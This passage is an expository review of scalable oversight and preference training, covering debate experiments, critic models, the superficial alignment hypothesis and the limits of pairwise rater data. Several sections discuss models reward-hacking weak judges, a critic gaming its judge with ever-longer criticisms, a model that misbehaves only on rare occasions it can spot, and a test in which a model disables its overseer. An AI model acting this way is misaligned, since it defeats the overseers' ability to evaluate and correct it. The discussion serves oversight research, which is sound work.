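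The weakness is that errors at one level can pass to the next. If the summary of chapter 3 leaves out a lost glove that identifies the murderer in chapter 29, an evaluator who reads only the chapter summaries may prefer a book summary that gets the plot wrong. Whoever evaluated the chapter 3 summary would have had no reason to think the glove mattered. Amplification has the same difficulty whenever a problem can't be divided into independent parts.

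### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

All three schemes assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, applied this assumption repeatedly in his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is easier for a person to evaluate an AI system than to do its work, easier still to evaluate the assistant that helps with that evaluation, and so on.

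The assumption is clearly true of backflips and prime numbers. It is less clear for a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program. Irving and colleagues say that nobody can judge such a move without being about as strong a player. But if another copy of the program shows the best reply, and the two copies play the game out, even a novice can count the final score. Evaluation becomes easy here only after the consequences of the move have been shown. Sometimes evaluation is the harder task. For example, a reviewer may have to search an entire long program to find a security flaw that someone hid in one place. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

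AI assistance therefore depends on a narrower assumption, that people can verify a flaw once somebody points it out. Leike described an OpenAI test of this assumption and called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and described what they had done, and OpenAI used RLHF to train a critic model to point out such flaws. The critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. But when people had to pick out wrong programs without running them, those with the critic's help did only slightly better on average, and the difference could have been due to chance.

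Assistance can also make people too trusting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence items, where human judgement was most needed. The more effective kind of help, showing them the model's own outputs, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had got right. On items it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Overseers most need help when the model is wrong, because their approval would then reward a mistake.

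Debate should do better here, because somebody argues against the wrong answer. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge can often ask questions. This resembles ordinary RLHF, where the rater hears only from the model being evaluated. Debate's early successes came mostly from reading tests in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in human consultancies of this kind, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that hiding the text creates an artificial barrier. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so part of it probably came from someone finding the right passage. An overseer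 of a highly capable system may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and made sure about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Reading the debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no real difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

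This supports the claim that debate helps people, but 57.6% accuracy is a poor training signal when guessing would give 50%. As with the robot hand, more comparisons would average out the judges' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. Majority votes among people who had read the debate did better, at 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not help. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so developers could discard the less confident verdicts, but they would then have far fewer to train on.

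Results for AI judges are more mixed, which matters because AI feedback is increasingly replacing human raters. In the same study, when the researchers gave the AI judges no false beliefs to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. There is also some evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct view 16.5% of the time and a false one only 8.6%. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

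In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic.

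Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Their approval rate for these fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both tasks also had answers that a program could check.

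Judging finished answers is also easier than judging a model that is being trained to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the harder case at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its scores rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start.

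Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without it and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who can't check answers don't know when to stop training. They also found that an even weaker judge could keep up if the debate had an extra round. But the critic soon learned to exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

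Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to evaluate. Leike described an experiment on school mathematics in which OpenAI trained one model to solve problems correctly, another to get wrong solutions accepted, and a small model to tell the difference. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's solutions. When OpenAI trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the first model solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training.

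### The objection that the approach cannot scale

Critics complain that RLHF sped up commercial AI and gave false reassurance. Some also make a more basic objection, that training on evaluations will not work for systems much more capable than people, whoever does the evaluating. Overseers can't practise on real examples of the most dangerous plans, so they may misjudge them. A model that works with tools, stored notes and other models can also become part of a larger system that nobody has evaluated as a whole. If these critics are right, RLHF was the first step in an approach that will not work for such systems, and its defenders accept that most of the benefits they claim would then not exist.

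Defenders reply first that most of these arguments apply only above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. Their aim is also more modest than controlling a superintelligence. Leike wants to align a system perhaps slightly more capable than people, well enough to trust it with research on aligning the next one. The overseer can improve along with the system it oversees. The same model can propose plans and help evaluate them using the same data, so the abilities that let it invent more sophisticated plans should also help it find flaws in them. The weakness of this argument, as some defenders admit, is that a model may understand something when it plans but not use that understanding when it answers the evaluator's questions.

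The available evidence partly supports the critics on unaided evaluation. OpenAI tested this by using small models in place of human raters to label training data for larger ones. The larger models clearly outperformed the small ones on ordinary language tasks, but barely did so when predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that plain RLHF will not scale, while noting that people make different mistakes from small models. Results with critic models and debate are more encouraging for assisted evaluation, but in most of these experiments the overseer was only moderately weaker than the system.

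They also provide little evidence about catastrophe problems, because they measure how well judges recognise bad work, and a model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity produces good work until then. Leike argues that better evaluation would still help. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor that is about as capable as the model and uses its full abilities should catch most attempts. He grants that a model could do nothing wrong on almost every task and misbehave only on rare occasions, although it would have to spend some effort on each task checking whether this was one of them.

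Defenders say it is an open empirical question how likely a model is to deceive its overseers in this way despite simple countermeasures. They think the existing arguments make such deception plausible but can't justify putting its probability at 90% instead of 50%. Researchers could learn more by building a small-scale version in which a model can get its reward by disabling the overseer. If weaker models behaved well and a more capable one went straight to disabling the overseer, without any failed attempts in between, that would be a strong warning. A good result would be less informative, because training with human evaluators might suppress such behaviour only in models the evaluators can still catch.

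## What preference training adds to a pretrained model

The robots and game-playing agents of 2017 mostly started with no prior training, so they learned nearly everything they could do from the reward. A pretrained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including many good answers and much advice on how to write them. The case for also training it on preferences is that predicting text never requires the model to favour the good answers. The main objection is that the pretrained model can already judge which answers are good, and preference training only gets it to use that judgement.

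### What predicting text leaves out

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a document continued, whether or not the continuation was any good. Ouyang and colleagues give two examples from GPT-3. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with similar writing assignments. When they showed it some code and asked what a list in the code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both responses are reasonable guesses about what comes next on a web page. The second failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge, since GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts.

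Supervised fine-tuning gives the model better text to imitate but uses the same loss as pretraining. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. Suppose a model is summarising a drug trial and gives "big" and "large" a 50% chance each where the writer put "large". Its loss on that word is log 2, or 0.69. If it gives "approved" and "rejected" a 50% chance each, the loss is also 0.69, although only getting the verdict wrong would mislead a reader. Someone comparing two summaries would overlook the adjective and reject the summary with the wrong verdict. The loss also rewards the model for imitating the poor demonstrations in its training set.

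Preferences matter partly because ordinary text rarely shows which of two answers is better. The exceptions are websites where readers vote, but votes depend on what those readers came for. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected example answers for an AI assistant. They could pick highly voted answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, more or less automatically, but they had to choose Reddit answers by hand because the most popular ones were often jokes or trolling.

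The argument also assumes that people can judge answers better than any they could write, just as they can judge a backflip without being able to do one. Its last premise is that comparing a model's own outputs exposes the mistakes it makes. People who write demonstrations have no reason to include the odd errors of a language model. But when the model writes an answer, one such error can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on, which makes the rest of the answer worse. If a rater compares two of the model's summaries and rejects the one that swaps two people's names, that choice counts directly against the error.

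### Stories, summaries and instructions

Ziegler and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 in 2019. They gave it short excerpts from books and asked raters to choose the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to score well on a classifier that separates positive from negative Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the version trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. This supports the premise that ordinary text lacks the right labels, because reviews are about the closest thing on the web to text that people have marked as happy or unhappy.

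Summarization was harder. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text.

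Copying sentences from the source is an easy way to make a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. Of those by the preference-trained model, which copied, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries made only claims that the source supported. The pretrained model without further training had 6 of each. A model trained to imitate human summaries had 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that many raters just checked for copying, which is quick. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters only 46% of the time.

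The version trained without fresh comparisons in this experiment often wrote inaccurate summaries, which supports the premise about exposing a model's own mistakes. But the copying suggests that people may not take the trouble to recognise a good summary, even when they can.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to make raters' judgments more reliable by giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and repeatedly checking their work. By the end, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

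A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these comparisons, wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to like, but after correcting for length, raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. They gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7, compared with 23% of the human ones. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it did nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries of similar length.

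This result is good evidence that training on comparisons can make a model outperform the demonstrations available to it. It is weaker evidence that people judge better than they write, because the judges and the writers were different people. Reddit users wrote the human summaries for their own posts, without the raters' instructions, and a careful rater might have written better ones.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. A good prompt therefore recovered part of the gain, and supervised fine-tuning recovered more.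 Contractors still preferred InstructGPT, which was also trained on comparisons, 73% of the time to the largest model trained on demonstrations alone.

That last figure is the most relevant to preference training. It supports the premise that people can convey more by judging than by writing, though the comparison was uneven because the later stages used many more prompts. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't just been fitted to the preferences of the people who trained it.

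Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and short factual questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For those tasks, Ouyang and colleagues had to pay people to make the judgements that InstructGPT learned from.

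InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the improvement was uneven. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper's summary reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, but its detailed results section calls the improvement small. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, even though contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

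Training also lowered the model's scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning reversed most of these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. A stronger KL penalty never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores and lost much of the reward.

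### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A 1.3-billion-parameter model can't contain more knowledge than GPT-3, so contractors probably preferred it for some other reason. Preference training used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that 5,000 choices were enough for style because pretrained models can already classify text as happy or sad after a handful of labels. All of this fits a rival account, in which a model acquires its judgement in pretraining and later training only elicits it.

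Zhou and colleagues named this account the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 example answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

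This is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it provides little evidence about preference training. All four competing models started from other base models, so the test doesn't show what training on comparisons would have added to LLaMA. Human preferences had also shaped many of the 1,000 examples. Four hundred were top-voted Stack Exchange answers and another 150 came from the most upvoted stories in a Reddit writing forum, so votes had picked out more than half before the researchers made their own selection. The experiment shows that a small amount of human judgement can have a large effect when people use it to choose the examples.

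Looking for more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 questions. They compared each token (a word or part of a word) with what the base model would have written next, given the question and the answer so far. The tuned model's choice was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens set a tone or a direction, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. The two models differed less later in an answer.

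These percentages probably understate the effect of tuning. The base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, which made it much easier to match the tuned model's choices. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer, as when it begins with "I cannot" rather than "Sure". Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, so in a 200-token answer the base model would probably have chosen a different token in 10 to 14 places.

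Lin and colleagues then tried replacing tuning with a prompt, called URIAL, that puts some rules and three carefully written question-and-answer pairs before the user's question. On their own test set, the base version of Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the official chat version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established test that follows each question with a second one and uses GPT-4 to mark the answers out of 10.

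| Model | First question: base with URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The original result held for Llama 2 70B on the first question, but most tuned models did better than their prompted base models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted score on the first question hardly changed, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Either the newer tuning added more ability or it brought out ability that a short prompt couldn't reach, and the scores don't show which. Some of the trouble with follow-up questions arose because URIAL's examples didn't include any. Adding them raised the follow-up score of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.31 to 6.44, but its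 tuned version scored 7.73.

Other results from the same study support the elicitation explanation. When the Mistral 7B base model always output its most probable next token, it scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Removing the questions from URIAL's examples and leaving only the answers barely lowered the score, from 6.99 to 6.94, so the examples seem to work largely by showing the base model what an answer should look like.

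### Style, skill and the length of a program

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that chat tests mostly measure style. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the *LIMA* model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

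Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Accuracy rose as a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied it by about the same factor. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. However, their experiments used worked solutions, so the results show that later training can improve a skill, but not that training on comparisons can.

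*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that *LIMA* and URIAL also leave open how much of ordinary tuning is superficial, because they show only that a superficial method can produce part of its effect. In the paper's experiments, retraining only a base model's final layer, which converts the model's internal state into words, wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

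Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the base model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of changes to the model's weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that with the base model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

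A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, when none of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. The researchers needed about 600 kilobytes to get the best score they could from the smaller Olmo 3 7B. After the developers' own post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. On this evidence, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training reduces the amount of added information needed to achieve it.

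Post-training also raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from another model, SmolLM3, on a mathematics test, from 58.4% to 82.8%. They note that the developers had included the training data for this test in post-training, which may explain some of the difference. They also can't prove that shorter programs don't exist, so the program lengths they report are upper limits.

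A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset held at most about 8 kilobytes. A ranking of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings held at most 76 kilobytes. That is enough to teach a model only a few facts, but plenty to select one way of answering from those it can already produce.

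However, a short program doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a program's length but not how long it runs, so a short program could include a long training run that teaches the model a lot. AlphaZero, for example, started from the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and learned to play far better than any person by practising against itself.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

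The exponential formula expresses the elicitation account mathematically, since reweighting can make a rare answer common but can't produce one that the starting model would never give. The copying summarisers are an example. Before preference training, GPT-2 began 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and afterwards 77.6%. When an article opened with a preamble, such as a label and a colon, the trained model almost never copied the opening, but neither did the original model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore couldn't conclude that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

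A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so in practice the limit is how rare an answer is under the starting model. Making an answer with starting probability p almost certain requires a KL divergence of about log(1/p), which is 6.9 for a chance of one in a thousand and 27.6 for one in a trillion. The model also has to produce the answer by chance before training can reward it. Ziegler and colleagues' runs drew two million continuations. In such a run, a kind of answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about 2,000 times, and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance would almost certainly never appear.

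This limit need not hold in real training. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding an answer to one prompt changes the answers to others. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. Shared weights can also do harm, as the drops in performance on reading comprehension and translation show.

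Shared weights also let skills accumulate. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. Its chance of solving the whole problem is one in ten billion, so training on that problem alone would have no correct solutions to reward. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to nine in ten, the chance becomes 35%. It hardly matters whether one calls this teaching or elicitation, since the base model could already do each step occasionally but would almost never have solved the whole problem.

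Developers depart from the formula in other ways. They usually start RLHF from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which can teach new material. They may also run several rounds and measure the penalty from the latest model each time, so that the rounds' effects on an answer's odds multiply. Two rounds that each multiply the odds by a thousand have the same effect as one that multiplies them by a million, but answers too rare to turn up in the first round can turn up in the second.

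A policy may also be unable to reach the distribution that the formula describes. Some alignment researchers illustrate this with a model that can only adjust how much it relies on each of three abilities: writing what is both true and persuasive, what is true, and what is merely persuasive. In the text the model learned from, truth and persuasiveness are correlated. If people keep only its most persuasive outputs, those outputs will tend to be truer. But if training rewards persuasiveness and the merely persuasive ability gets the most reward, the model will come to rely on that ability alone, and its persuasive outputs will no longer tend to be truer. With a KL penalty and a flexible enough model this shouldn't happen, but nobody knows how flexible real models are in this respect.

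Ziegler and colleagues checked how closely training follows the formula in a simple case, with the review classifier as the reward. After training on two million continuations, their policies earned clearly less reward than the best possible policy at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap.

### Telling teaching from elicitation

One way to test whether preference training adds abilities or selects among existing ones is to leave the base model unchanged and select from its outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes pretraining as producing a "capable but undirected" distribution, and notes that developers can apply preferences either in training or afterwards, with methods such as best-of-N. If best-of-N matches a model trained on the same reward, training has mostly selected among outputs the base model could already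 produce. If the tuned model regularly gives correct answers that never appear in a million samples from the base model, it has gained something that matters in practice. Multiple-choice tests can't distinguish these cases, because twenty random guesses among four options include the right one 99.7% of the time.

Another experiment would use information that could not have been in the pretraining data, such as the name of the mayor of an invented town. A demonstration can state the name, but comparisons can convey it only if the model happens to guess it. If a model learned such facts as fast from comparisons as from demonstrations, that would be strong evidence against the elicitation account. It would also help to have the same people spend equal time writing demonstrations for one copy of a base model and comparing outputs for another.

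Researchers can also compare a base model directly with its tuned version, provided they control for format, since a base model may do badly only because it has never seen a chat layout. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested how well seven such pairs applied written criteria to 300 items, giving both versions the same plain prompt with six worked examples. Post-training helped on criteria where performance was already improving but made almost no difference where performance had plateaued, and at 32 billion parameters the tuned model did worse than its base. The answer key was the consensus of other tuned models, which if anything should have favoured the tuned versions.

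For longer tasks, the main difference seems to be reliability. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base and tuned versions of two recent models, Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5, on fixing bugs in real software. The base version of Qwen3.5 edited and tested code in many of its attempts, but often failed to recover from a mistake or to finish. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 tended to keep reading files without changing anything. The tuned versions were much more reliable at editing, testing, recovering and submitting. But they ran on different supporting software from the base versions, so the study can't measure how much post-training contributed, and post-training today includes far more than preference training.

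*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the internal components that lead Llama 3.1 8B to agree with a wrong answer when the prompt includes someone's opinion in its favour. The base model already had these components. Post-training amplified the ones that carry the stated opinion and left those that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged, which brought out a fault in the base model.

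*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of preference training. It tracked two faults, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition, through controlled training runs on several model families, and mapped the internal activity patterns associated with each. Supervised fine-tuning altered these patterns substantially. Training on a reward changed how the models behaved but left the patterns largely as they were, roughly as the formula predicts. Two faults are a narrow basis for a general rule, and neither is a skill that a model might have to learn. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and reached a compatible conclusion, that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

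Post-training moves a model from what people would say towards what they want to be told, and it also makes the model worse at predicting their behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted people's behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect is small, but it appears in both chat and reasoning models and has grown over successive generations of Qwen. The researchers doubt that tuned models are merely less varied, because a model that only became more confident in the same most likely response would still be right as often as before.

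## What a comparison between two answers leaves out

Preference training can only bring out what the raters' choices record, and a choice between two answers records very little. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. The first answer is short and friendly. It recommends paracetamol and says an occasional ibuprofen is fine with food. The second is long and badly organised. It also recommends paracetamol, but it says to avoid ibuprofen and to ring the clinic if the pain lasts more than a few days. The first answer is wrong, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, even when taken with food. A rater who doesn't know this will probably choose the first answer because it is clearer.

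Raters can choose the same answer for different reasons. Some just like short answers. Others have thought about what a worried patient needs and decided that clarity matters most. A pharmacist who picks the long answer is using expert knowledge, while someone else may pick it because they think it's wrong for a chatbot to sound confident about medicine. The dataset records only which answer was chosen. But a developer would want to treat these cases differently, by giving people with different tastes different answers, trusting the pharmacist about ibuprofen, and finding a fair procedure for the moral disagreement.

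Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it shows that one option is better but not in what way. This matters for training because a reward model has to extend the raters' choices to answers nobody has rated. A rater who liked a long answer for its warning and one who liked it for its length may choose differently on the next pair.

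### The assumptions behind a single reward

The usual justification for giving each answer a single score is a theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. One is completeness, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Another is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the conditions hold for RLHF data.

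A person's preferences are incomplete when two options are good in such different ways that the person can't rank them. This differs from indifference. If a rater were indifferent between a friendly answer and a careful one, fixing a typo in the friendly one should make the rater prefer it. If it doesn't, the two answers weren't equal on a common scale. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences. Rating interfaces often hide them. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no option for a tie, so a rater who couldn't decide still had to favor one answer.

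Training a reward model also assumes that preferences are stable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that how an interface displays choices influences which one people pick, and that a rater's preferences may shift over a long labelling session. They leave the size of the second effect for developers to measure, so it is more a plausible worry than a finding.

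Some changes of preference are harmless. If the patient learns about the bleeding risk and switches to the long answer, a developer can reasonably aim for what the patient prefers once informed. But people also come to prefer what they are used to, which now includes chatbots. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction. If so, a developer who measures only satisfaction can't tell whether a system serves its users or has led them to want what it provides.

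The third assumption is that raters' errors are random and so largely cancel out. If 101 raters judge a pair independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the mistake about ibuprofen is hard to spot, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters makes the wrong label more likely.

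A developer also can't tell from the clicks alone which kind of error occurred. A rater who overlooked the danger and a rater who knew about it but cared more about clarity click on the same answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Even the theory that people are trying to get what they least want can fit the data.

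### How often raters disagree, and why

The last assumption is that developers can pool raters' judgments as if the raters were interchangeable, and treat disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this with the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers each judged by four people, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, the figure was 24%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

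The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most disagreement between raters reflects real differences rather than noise. People want different lengths and layouts, or read the same request differently. A minority of disputes involve errors in the answers, and in those one side may simply be right. If one of four raters is a pharmacist who catches a medication error the others miss, a majority vote would discard the only informed label.

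Disagreement among raters is hard to see in a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled labels from HelpSteer2 to predict scores on a five-point scale. When raters agreed, it scored the chosen answer 1.57 points higher on average. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it still scored one answer 1.34 points higher. Training on every individual label didn't fix this. The researchers also trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer, and it was clearly better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

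Pooled judgments also depend on who the raters are. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed InstructGPT's contractors anonymously, 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors had also passed a selection test and followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their labels mix their own views with the company's. Lambert and colleagues list as an open question whether such raters follow their own views or the company's when the two conflict.

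### Three raters and a majority cycle

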